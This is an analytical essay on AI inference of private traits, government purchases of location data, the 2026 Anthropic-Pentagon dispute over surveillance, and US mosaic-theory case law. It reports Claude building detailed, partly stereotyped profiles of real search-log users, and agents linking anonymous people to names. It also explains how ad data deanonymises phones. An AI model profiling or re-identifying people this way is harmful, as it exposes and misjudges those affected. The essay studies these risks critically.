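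Some of these conclusions are much better supported than others. The woman had searched for a Houston school district, local television news and several shops, which would be hard to explain if she lived elsewhere. The evidence about her job was searches for probation officers' jokes and a conference on crime victims, which Claude acknowledged could come from a probation officer, someone who works with victims, or a relative of either. Claude pieced the romance together from searches about flirting, online friendship and whether people on the internet are what they seem. That story fits the searches well, but nobody asked her whether it was true.

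The logs have been public for twenty years, so Claude had almost certainly trained on them, and this woman's case is one of the best known. The experimenter found that Claude recognised only the most famous users but still produced detailed profiles of others. It also tended to assume that one person had made all the searches on an account. Families often shared an account in 2006, so a husband's illness could end up in his wife's profile.

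In another profile, Claude presented a stereotype as an inference. The user had searched for Catholic relics and saints, and also for gay male models, and Claude concluded that the user was going through an inner struggle. One reader objected that plenty of gay Catholics are at peace with both their faith and their sexuality. The searches showed only that the user had both interests, and Claude assumed they were in conflict.

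### What "accurate" means

The accuracy of such inferences is hard to measure because researchers seldom know the truth about the people they study. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to guard against such inferences, notes that this research lacks real-world datasets.

Staab and colleagues inferred the Reddit users' probable characteristics from their comments, without asking the users themselves, and counted GPT-4 as right when it agreed. If a researcher and the model both attributed a comment about engines to a man, the model's answer counted as correct whether or not a man wrote it. When a second researcher checked about a quarter of the data, the two researchers agreed on 90% of the labels they were both fairly sure about.

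The 85.5% also excludes most of what the researchers could not infer. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 facts, but the test used only the 1,066 (about a quarter) that a researcher had felt fairly certain about. The comments came from forums chosen because people were likely to reveal such facts there, including many devoted to a single city or state. So GPT-4 was very good at finding what a careful human reader would find, but the experiment doesn't show that it could infer all eight attributes for any Reddit user.

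The team did run one test with independent labels, using tweets by 1,900 people whose sex was known. GPT-4 inferred their sex correctly 90.2% of the time, while the best specialised program in an earlier competition had scored 82.2% on similar data. This is stronger evidence that the model can infer a fact correctly, though only for one attribute with two possible answers.

An accuracy figure also depends on how common the trait is. The best-known dispute about this concerns a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook study. They trained a neural network on photographs from a dating site and reported that it could tell gay men from straight men about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human judges. The data contained equal numbers of gay and straight people, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

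Outside the laboratory, the two groups are far from equal in size. Suppose that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that a program classifies 80% of the gay men and 80% of the straight men correctly. It will flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men, so only 17% of the men it flags will be gay. A program that called everyone straight would be right 95% of the time without identifying a single gay man. The same caution applies to the 88% in the Facebook study, which is the chance of correctly telling a gay man from a straight man when given one of each.

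The method can still do harm. Someone who looks only at the highest scores can get better precision, while missing most gay men. But the headline figure doesn't measure how likely a man is to be gay once the program has flagged him.

Wang and Kosinski thought their result fitted a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Critics argued that the network had mainly detected choices such as grooming, glasses and camera angle. Dating photographs are poor evidence for the biological explanation because people choose them to attract a particular kind of partner.

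If the clues are mostly styling, people can change them to protect their privacy, and the program may fail on passport photographs. But some gay men adopt a style partly so that other gay men will recognise them, and the program lets anyone read a signal meant for a few people. If the clues are in the bones of the face, people can't hide them. Either way, police in a country that punishes homosexuality could use the program.

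### When the guess is wrong

Those police could also arrest some of the 190 straight men. A person can lose a job, an insurance policy or their freedom because someone believed a wrong inference about them. Such an inference may still not look like a breach of privacy, because it reveals nothing true.

False statements are more convincing among true ones, because a reader who recognises the right employer, university and home town has little reason to doubt the rest. At 93% accuracy, Chen and colleagues' agent would get about seven of the 96 facts in each profile wrong. With GPT-4.1, it collected about 101 facts per person and got roughly 21 wrong.

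A wrong inference about a location can harm people who have no connection to the target, since someone who trusts it may turn up at a stranger's door. Even Shi and colleagues' protective tool carries this risk, because the false clues it adds to a picture point to a real place where other people may live.

A wrong inference can be hard to correct without giving up more privacy. An employee whose company wrongly infers that she is seriously ill may have to show her medical records to prove that she is well. She also has to know about the inference, and the company can pass her over for promotion without mentioning it.

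## From one target to a whole population

A stalker needs to identify only one person, but an agency that wants to watch a whole population needs data on nearly everyone, a way to link each person's records, analysis cheap enough to run on all of them, and officials who act on the results.

Advertising companies and data brokers built up the supply of data largely without AI. Ordinary software can join most of that data, because records from the same phone share a label. AI helps more when records have no label in common, such as an anonymous post and a court file. It makes the most difference to analysis, because nobody can hire enough people to read what millions write. Acting on the results still takes staff, though software can give them a much longer list of people to visit, question or refuse a visa.

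### What the US government buys

Much of this data comes from advertising. Apps and websites sell advertising space in auctions that last milliseconds, and the digital rights group EFF explains how these auctions leak people's locations. When someone opens a weather app, an advertising company sends a description of the user to thousands of potential buyers. The description may include the phone's GPS coordinates, the name of the app, the user's presumed interests and an advertising ID, a number that Apple or Google assigns to each phone. Every bidder receives this description, even if it loses the auction, so a data broker can pose as an advertiser and keep the data. The Federal Trade Commission found that one broker, Mobilewalla, had collected data on over a billion people, about 60% of it from such auctions.

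Brokers also pay app developers to include code that reports users' locations. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, describes how the company X-Mode collected locations this way from a weather app and from popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. X-Mode sold the data to US military customers.

An advertising ID works like the fixed number in a tyre sensor. It doesn't contain a name, but it links records of the same phone from different apps, so a broker can sort billions of records into one location trail per phone. AI can match names to these trails faster than any human, as the ACLU and CDT warn, but ordinary software with a list of home addresses can often do it too, because most phones are at their owners' homes overnight.

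Several parts of the US military have bought such data. By January 2021, according to ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying the locations of American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept them in a separate database that analysts could search with internal approval, without asking a court. Special Operations Command bought Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. The National Security Agency (NSA) and others bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

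The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is another customer. Its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ran a pilot project from 2019 to 2021 using location data that came partly from advertising auctions. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* reports this from an internal document. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, stopped buying phone locations in 2023 after an investigation by the department's inspector general. It has since resumed the purchases, according to a March letter from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat from Oregon.

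ICE bought two products from Penlink in September 2025 for $2 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Webloc shows which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else they have been, while Tangles monitors social media and can try to identify faces. According to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, ICE awarded the contract without competing bids. ICE then cancelled a briefing for Congress the day before it was due.

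The government can also combine bought data with its own. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that ICE receives taxpayer data from the tax authority, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from airport security. These records can supply the names and home addresses that advertising data lacks.

### What agencies are known to do with AI

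DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists ELITE, a tool ICE has deployed that uses generative AI to extract addresses from rap sheets, warrants and other documents that officers find slow to read. Rap sheets are the criminal-history summaries at issue in Charles Medico's case. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* reports that the tool puts potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come from the health department and other sources.

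ACLU and CDT give two more examples. CBP uses a predictive program to analyse drivers' travel patterns and pick out "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department uses AI to search social media posts for alleged sympathy with terrorists.

The evidence about bought advertising data is weaker. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* quotes an ICE document describing Penlink's product as offering "both forensic and predictive analytics". This shows what ICE thought it was buying, but not what the predictions are, how good they are or whether anyone has used them. ACLU and CDT write that AI can digest in moments what would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months, but describe no case in which an agency did this with purchased location data. They also acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about how the government uses AI.

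None of these documents shows an agency using a language model to profile Americans from phone location data it bought. This is only weak evidence that no agency does so, because agencies don't have to publicly list their national security uses of AI.

### One million accounts

An error rate that hardly matters when searching for one person can make a search of a whole population unreliable. Suppose an agency compares one million anonymous accounts with its database of people of interest, and only 1% of the accounts belong to anyone in the database. The software correctly matches 45% of these, about the recall that Lermen and colleagues achieved with LinkedIn profiles, but it also wrongly matches 1% of the remaining accounts to someone in the database.

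- Correct matches: 10,000 × 0.45 = 4,500
- Wrong matches: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900
- Precision: 4,500 ÷ 14,400 = 31%

The software correctly rejects 99% of the accounts that have no match, but there are so many of those accounts that more than two in three of the matches it reports are wrong.

The 1% is an assumption. The LinkedIn test, where every target had an account to find, produced one wrong answer per 220 targets. At that rate, the agency would get as many wrong matches as correct ones, 4,500 of each.

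Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a true match. If half of them did, the same software would produce 225,000 correct matches and 5,000 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. An agency could bring the share closer to half by using a register of the whole population instead of a list of suspects. But each account would then have many more lookalikes in the database, so the software would probably miss more people and make more false matches.

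A second check can remove most of the errors if it relies on different information. Suppose the writer of an anonymous account mentions being at a concert last Friday. The agency can look up whether the candidate's phone was there. If the check confirms 90% of the correct matches and only 5% of the wrong ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a match is right by 18, which is about 4.2 bits of evidence.

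| Matches that remain | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first search | 4,500 | 9,900 | 31% |
| After one independent check | 4,050 | 495 | 89% |
| After two independent checks | 3,645 | 25 | 99% |
| After one check that reuses the same clues | 4,050 | 5,940 | 41% |

The last row assumes the agency has another language model read the same posts. Most of the 9,900 wrong candidates were selected because they resemble the writer, so the other model may make the same mistakes. If it confirms 60% of the wrong matches, precision rises only to 41%.

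The 90% figure for the independent check is a high estimate, since no broker has a record of every phone. Even so, the calculation suggests why an agency would want many kinds of data on the same people. The agency can use each new dataset to test matches from the others, so high error rates may not protect people for long.

### Why an agency may act on poor matches

A match that is 31% likely to be right is poor evidence, but it can be a useful tip. An officer who picked one of the million accounts at random would have a 1% chance of finding someone in the database, so the search makes the officer's chances 31 times as good.

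With 9,900 wrong matches and 4,500 correct ones, following up all of them is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct match is more than 2.2 times the harm of a wrong one. The agency will mostly count the harm to itself, such as an officer's wasted afternoon, and may leave out the harm to the person the officer stops or questions.

Some operations don't need accurate information about any particular person. According to 404 Media, ICE uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living. If ELITE maps 100 targets in a neighbourhood and only 31 of the addresses are right, the neighbourhood may still look like a good place to send officers, who could then also go to the 69 wrong addresses. Biometric Update notes that a search warrant requires specific facts about an individual, and that a likelihood score does not by itself establish that someone is at an address. That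 requirement limits searches that need a warrant, but it doesn't stop an agency from using the scores to decide where to go.

The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. The figure includes only publicly known cases, and without the total number of searches, we can't calculate an error rate. The cases show that officers sometimes treat a match as much more than a tip.

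A surveillance system can affect people even if nobody acts on its output. Someone who believes the government links anonymous accounts to names may stop posting about politics, whether or not the links are correct.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, argued publicly about whether the government should be free to use AI to analyse data it had bought. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

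In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei published his refusal the day before. In it, he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and said that mass domestic surveillance was legal only to the extent that the law had not caught up with AI. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

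Anthropic and the Pentagon's disagreement over surveillance was largely about purchased data. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had agreed to let the NSA use Claude on communications gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI, according to The Republic.

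In the negotiations, Anthropic also warned that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Ko and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, since their agents linked anonymous customers to names while answering ordinary business questions.

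Before AI, agencies could already use bought location data to follow particular phones or watch particular places. According to EFF, ICE, CBP and the FBI bought such data from a broker called Venntel and used it to identify immigrants whom officers later arrested. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that analysing bought data in bulk was legal, but he exaggerated in saying it had never been useful before AI. AI would make it more practical to study everyone in the data at once and to combine their movements with what they write.

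Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Amodei, however, called one form of mass surveillance legal. Both could be right if Parnell didn't count the analysis of purchased data as surveillance, but then his assurance would not cover the practice that worried Amodei.

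Michael also told Pirate Wires (2026) that domestic surveillance was "not our business" because the Pentagon was neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA are both part of the Pentagon, and both have bought data about Americans. His better argument was that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a massive scale, so he thought it "sort of nuts" for one of them to tell the government that it couldn't do the same. Unlike the government, Anthropic can't arrest anyone, but Michael had a point that keeping the data from the government would leave it available to many others.

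OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that the deal did not explicitly prohibit analyzing commercially available data. According to Nazzaro, after a backlash OpenAI added a promise that its systems would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. The word "intentionally" may weaken the promise. ACLU and CDT point out that agencies buy global datasets to study foreigners, keep the Americans' data that comes with them, and call this collection unintentional.

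Such contract terms also depend on the customer's honesty. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its restrictions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

Wyden sided with Anthropic. In Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic*, he argues that data for sale is as sensitive as information the government collects itself, and that AI profiles built from it would be a "chilling expansion of mass surveillance". He says such data sells for pennies and could make people targets for legal activities. He also wrote to Anthropic and three of its rivals to ask whether they prohibit government customers from analysing location and browsing data.

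In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the privacy group EPIC, Scott (2026) connects the dispute to Congress's 2015 ban on the bulk collection of Americans' records under foreign intelligence law. He writes that agencies now undermine the ban by buying data instead. He argues that AI makes this far more serious because the government will no longer be limited by the number of people available to sort through the data. Scott notes the irony that Anthropic apparently accepted the use of Claude on intercepted foreign communications, which include many messages to and from Americans.

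In March, Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

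On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, so whatever the court decides, they won't settle whether the government may use AI to analyse the data it buys.

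### Collection or analysis

Defenders of government purchases first point out that they are lawful. Greg Nojeim of the CDT, who opposes them, told Gizmodo that the Pentagon's purchases are technically legal for now. Intelligence agencies treat commercial data as publicly available, so they see no need for a warrant, though the constitutional limits on such purchases are disputed. On this view, it would be odd to bar an American agency from buying a dataset that a foreign company or an advertiser can buy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. He writes for a think tank allied with the administration, but the concern doesn't depend on which party is in power.

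Agencies also have good reasons to analyse data. Bang and Gallagher report that bought records can provide valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. Government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind without open sources. The error calculation supports this argument best when an investigator starts with a crime and a few suspects, because the true match is probably among them and someone has time to check each one. Neither condition holds when a search starts with a million people.

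Other critics of Anthropic's position dislike the purchases as much as it does, but think the real problem is collection and that rules about analysis come too late. EFF wants advertising companies to remove precise locations from their auctions. It also wants Google to switch off advertising IDs by default, following Apple, which has made apps ask users for access to them since 2021. These changes would protect people from stalkers, thieves and foreign spies as well as from their own government, whichever AI model an agency used. A restriction on analysis is easier to escape. When Anthropic refused to drop its terms, Hegseth pointed out that he had many other suppliers.

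Others think analysis now matters more. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the main limit on surveillance used to be collection and is now the ability to analyse. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, similarly argues that governments had gathered far more data than they could interpret, and that AI lets them interpret it. Limits on future collection wouldn't affect the records that brokers and agencies already hold. They also wouldn't cover public posts, which people want strangers to read but may not want linked to a name, an illness or a place of worship.

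The two problems also make each other worse. Recording every conversation in a city would once have been nearly pointless, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings. Amodei has argued that AI could transcribe and interpret them, which would give a government a reason to make them.

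## The mosaic theory in American courts

The mosaic theory partly determines whether American agencies need a warrant to assemble large numbers of individually harmless records. The US government relied on the idea behind the theory to keep its own records secret decades before judges considered it as a protection for people under surveillance.

### The government's own mosaic

In the 1970s, opponents of the Vietnam War sued because they believed the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages, which the government refused to confirm or deny. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal. It compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which an analyst fits together thousands of seemingly harmless details. This reasoning kept the plaintiffs from finding out whether the agency had spied on them.

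Two years later, in *Halperin v. CIA*, the same court let the CIA withhold the names of private lawyers it had hired and the fees it had paid them. A foreign analyst who saw a large legal bill might infer the size of the operation behind it.

*CIA v. Sims* (1985) was a Supreme Court case about MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that included giving people drugs without their knowledge. A lawyer and a doctor from a public-interest group had asked who carried out the research and where. The Court let the CIA withhold even the names of universities and other institutions, because someone familiar with the project might use them to work out who the researchers were.

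The government's rules on classified information follow the same logic. President Obama's 2009 order let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together revealed a sensitive connection that none of them revealed alone.

The law professor David Pozen examined these cases in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He thought the theory was essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. It is much harder for a judge to check whether a lawyer's fee might reveal a secret when combined with other, unidentified information than to check whether a document names a spy. Pozen found that agencies had used the argument more aggressively after the September 11 attacks, and he urged judges to examine it more closely. In 2003, for example, the D.C. Circuit had let the government withhold the names of people it detained while investigating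 the attacks. Judge David Sentelle wrote that a complete list would give terrorists a composite picture of the investigation.

In *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court had meanwhile used similar reasoning to protect a private citizen, Charles Medico, but only from journalists. No federal appeals court had yet used it to protect a citizen from the police.

### A month of driving

The Fourth Amendment version of the theory can be written as a short argument:

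1. Seeing someone once in a public place is not a search.
2. A month of such sightings reveals habits and relationships that no single sighting reveals.
3. So the month can be a search, even though no single sighting is.

The mosaic theory starts from settled law. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car on public roads with the help of a radio beeper, because anyone could have watched the car go by. But the theory also requires courts to judge surveillance by what it reveals as a whole, which they had not normally done. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the law professor Orin Kerr, who named the theory in a 2010 blog post, calls the usual method "sequential" because a court examines each police action separately. If none of them is a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply.

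The case that changed this began when police suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of running a cocaine ring. Agents got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove, but the warrant required them to install it in the District of Columbia within ten days. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days, the tracker reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, every seven seconds while it was moving. The resulting 2,000 pages of data linked Jones to a house where agents found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

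In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), named after the club's manager, the D.C. Circuit overturned Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that Jones had not exposed his month of movements to the public, because the chance that any stranger would observe all of them was "essentially nil". Ginsburg also argued that the month as a whole revealed more than the trips did separately. A single visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. A missing trip can also be revealing, such as when someone stops going to church. Ginsburg cited *Reporters Committee*, and also *Sims*, where the same reasoning had protected the CIA.

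Sentelle, who had accepted the composite picture in 2003, disagreed. When the court declined to rehear the case, he wrote in dissent that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero", a line quoted by the legal website Lawfare. His two positions are compatible, because a secrecy case is about the harm that disclosure could do, while the test for a search is whether someone could reasonably expect privacy. But the arithmetic is unconvincing, because a sighting outside a clinic carries some information. The law treats its value as zero only because drivers can't expect other people not to look, and that doesn't settle how the law should treat someone who looks for a month.

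When the Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that there had been a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion rested on the narrow ground that the agents had trespassed on the car by attaching the tracker. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that long-term tracking was a search in itself. Kerr points out that the judges who favoured the theory had each proposed a different test:

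| Judge | What makes surveillance a search |
|---|---|
| Ginsburg (*Maynard*) | No stranger could realistically have observed all of it |
| Alito, for four justices (*Jones*) | People would not expect the police to do this for this kind of crime |
| Sotomayor (*Jones*) | The government can learn about people's politics, religion and sex lives more or less at will |

Alito wrote that the police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks were up, but didn't say when. He suggested that they might be allowed to track someone for longer when investigating an extraordinary offence. Scalia asked what the rule would be for two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist.

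After Jones won, prosecutors prepared to retry him using four months of phone-tower records in place of the GPS data. They had obtained the records with court orders that required less evidence than a warrant does.

### Phone records and the seven-day line

The Supreme Court ruled on such records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A jury had convicted Timothy Carpenter of armed robberies of phone and electronics shops. The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers his phone had connected to, again without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. Each point placed him within a wedge-shaped area of one-eighth to four square miles, which is much less precise than GPS.

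The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Carpenter had given his location to his phone company. The Court voted five to four not to extend the doctrine to these records. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of" their physical movements. A phone goes almost everywhere with its owner and creates location records whether or not the owner wants them. Phone companies keep these records for every customer, so the police can retrace the past movements of someone they had no reason to suspect at the time. Roberts also stressed that this takes much less effort than following a suspect on foot.

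The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search and declined to say whether a shorter period would be. It used seven days because one of the court orders in the case had asked for that much data, and nobody had shown that seven days of records reveal something that six days do not.

The majority opinion in *Carpenter* applied the mosaic theory without clearly adopting it. Wilson argues in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* that the Court added a stage to the test from *Jones*. A court first asks whether a type of data could, in aggregate, expose someone's private life, and only then whether the police obtained enough of it to do so. This reading is plausible because Roberts discussed what phone records in general can reveal before he mentioned the seven days of records in the case. But the second stage still requires a numerical threshold, and lower courts chose different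 ones.

| Case | Phone location data | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. Wilkerson* | More than six hours of past records | Yes |
| *People v. Edwards* | Two days of past records | No |
| *People v. Simpson* | Three days of past records | Yes |
| *State v. Gibbs* | Five days of past records | Yes |
| *Sims v. State* | Less than three hours of live tracking | No |
| *State v. Muhammad* | Any live tracking | Yes |

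The *Simpson* court thought the difference between three days and seven was too small to matter. Another court could say the same about the difference between two days and three, and so on down to a single hour. Massachusetts's six-hour limit came from an earlier state case. According to Fairbanks's *Masterpiece or Mess* (2021), the judges in that case stressed the value of a clear rule but never explained why they chose six hours. The Supreme Court did not rule on phone location data again until *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026.

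### Baltimore's dots

Jones and Carpenter were suspects whose names the police already knew. In 2020, the Baltimore police began photographing almost everyone who went outdoors in the city, in images too coarse to show who they were. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a contractor flew planes over the city for about twelve hours a day, weather permitting, and covered around 90% of it. The cameras took one picture a second, each showing about 32 square miles. Every person or vehicle appeared as a single pixel.

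After a shooting, an armed robbery or a carjacking, analysts looked for the dots at the scene. They could follow a dot backwards and forwards in time, note where it stopped, and then follow the dots it had met. The contractor was supposed to keep unused images for only 45 days, but an outside audit found that it had at first kept all of them indefinitely and later kept most of them.

A group of community activists sued. The trial judge refused to halt the flights, reasoning that the police could not follow anyone from one day to the next because the images showed only anonymous dots and the planes didn't fly at night. By the time the full Fourth Circuit ruled, the pilot programme had ended and the contractor had deleted all but 14.2% of the images. The police could still consult the remaining images, more than 950,000 of them, so the court decided the case anyway. By eight votes to seven,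 it held that looking at the images was a search and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

Chief Judge Roger Gregory gave several reasons why the dots were not really anonymous. Most people start and end the day at home, so the police could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, then pick up the dot that left it the next morning. They could also check the tracks against street cameras and licence-plate readers, which the contract allowed the company to connect to its software. The activists had also submitted de Montjoye and colleagues' finding that four location points single out 95% of phone users. The trial judge had disregarded it because it came from phone records, but Gregory thought the source of the data was "entirely irrelevant".

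Gregory was wrong about this, because the phone data already linked every position to the same phone. A track in Baltimore often lasted a few hours or less and broke off when someone went indoors. Analysts had to work out which tracks belonged to the same person before they had several points to use, and they would still need the person's name.

The argument about houses and plate readers is much better, because it explains how the police could reconnect the tracks and find the name. The audit described the police doing something similar. In one investigation, they watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked people who came and went. In another, they followed a vehicle over three days and listed eleven places where it stopped. Gregory mentioned these cases but did not rely on them, because the audit was not part of the trial record.

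The trial judge had also accused the activists of lumping separate police tools together and calling the whole investigation a search. Gregory answered that the search was opening the aerial images. The cameras, plate readers and reasoning mattered because they showed what the police could learn from the images. Otherwise, he wrote, the law would allow "inference to insulate a search". The court thus applied its rule to obtaining the data, but to decide whether that was a search, it considered how the police could combine the data, identify people and draw inferences about them.

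In dissent, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson pointed out that Baltimore had 335 murders in 2020 and that the Supreme Court had allowed much more detailed aerial photographs. He complained that the majority had contradicted the trial judge's findings based on fewer than a hundred pages of evidence. He also noted that an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of someone's movements, whereas phone records are cheap to use. This is a good answer to *Carpenter*, which relied heavily on low cost, but it would no longer be one if software could follow the dots, and the police could then run that software on old images.

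### Cameras that stay in one place

Three weeks later, another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, refused to aggregate the government's observations and ruled for the government in *United States of America v. Travis Tuggle* (2021). The opinion opens with an imagined country in which cameras on doorbells, cars and traffic lights record everyone who leaves home.

Agents had put three cameras on poles around Tuggle's home without a warrant, two nearby and one a block away. *Telephone Pole Cameras and Long-Term Government Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2021) reports that the cameras recorded around the clock and that at least one stayed up for 18 months. According to FEDagent's *Prolonged Warrantless Monitoring From Pole Cameras Not A Fourth Amendment Violation*, the court reasoned that the agents had used a technology in public use, from a place where they were entitled to be, to record what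 anyone could see. The court acknowledged the appeal of the mosaic theory and asked, "How much pole camera surveillance is too much?" It did not try to answer, because the Supreme Court had not expressly approved the theory and other federal appeals courts had allowed similar cameras.

Eighteen months is almost twenty times as long as the police tracked Jones, so duration alone can't explain why the two cases came out differently. A tracker follows a person everywhere, while a pole camera records one spot. Gregory made the same distinction in the Baltimore case, saying that pole cameras generally capture only individual trips. The distinction is less persuasive when the camera points at someone's front door. The footage doesn't show where people go, but it does show when they leave and return, who visits and who stays the night. After a year and a half, it could easily reveal that someone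 had lost a job or started a relationship.

Charles House later asked the Seventh Circuit to reconsider its decision, but the court stood by it in *United States of America v. Charles House* (2024). Other judges have disagreed. In 2021, the Colorado Supreme Court held that three months of filming a suspect's fenced yard from a pole was a search. In 2022, the First Circuit's six judges split three to three over whether eight months of such filming was a search. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Tuggle's case, and Khabbaz suggests in *Unmanned Stakeouts* that advocates take the mosaic theory to state courts instead.

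### Kerr's objections

Kerr accepts that courts should strengthen privacy when technology gives the police much greater powers. But he thinks the mosaic theory is a bad way to do it, because it raises questions that judges can't answer consistently.

He begins with how to count time. Suppose the limit is seven days, and the police set a tracker to record a car's position once a month at midnight. After a month they have a single data point, which could count as a month of tracking or as one observation. Or they might track someone for five days, give up, and track the same person for three more days several years later. A court would have to decide whether the earlier days still count toward the limit.

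It is also unclear which data belong in the same mosaic. The police followed Jones with a GPS tracker, phone records and officers watching him in person. Six days of one method, three of another and one of the third could count as ten days of surveillance, or as six if each method is counted separately. Card purchases, email addresses and websites visited can reveal as much about a person's life as location does, so they might belong in the mosaic too. If state police track a suspect for five days and federal agents track him for another five, each agency could stay within a limit that the combined ten days would exceed.

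The mosaic theory also complicates warrants and remedies. A warrant must describe the particular place police will search, but a mosaic covers everywhere a person goes. If police track someone for ten days under a seven-day limit, a court could exclude all the evidence or only the last three days of it. Excluding all of it would punish police for the first seven days, which were lawful at the time, while excluding only three days would let them keep most of the mosaic.

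Kerr also worries that by the time courts had settled these questions for one technology, the police would be using another. And legislators might leave the subject to the courts, although legislation can set exact limits and is easy to change. As modest evidence, he notes that bills on location tracking stalled in Congress after *Jones*. He would rather have judges decide that a technique is always a search or never one. The Supreme Court took that approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), when it held, without asking how long the police had listened, that bugging a phone booth was a search.

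*Carpenter* answered some of his questions. It treated obtaining the records as the search and generally required a warrant. It had less effect on remedies than its fame suggests. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* reports that courts generally rejected later challenges to phone records because police had obtained them in good faith before the ruling. Carpenter's own conviction survived for that reason.

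### The replies

*A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), by the law professors David Gray and Danielle Keats Citron, replies that drawing lines is no harder here than elsewhere in Fourth Amendment law. For example, police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, and courts decide case by case whether a stop lasted too long, with no fixed time limit. Kerr's answer to this kind of argument is that a vague standard is easier to apply than a theory whose own supporters don't say how it should work.

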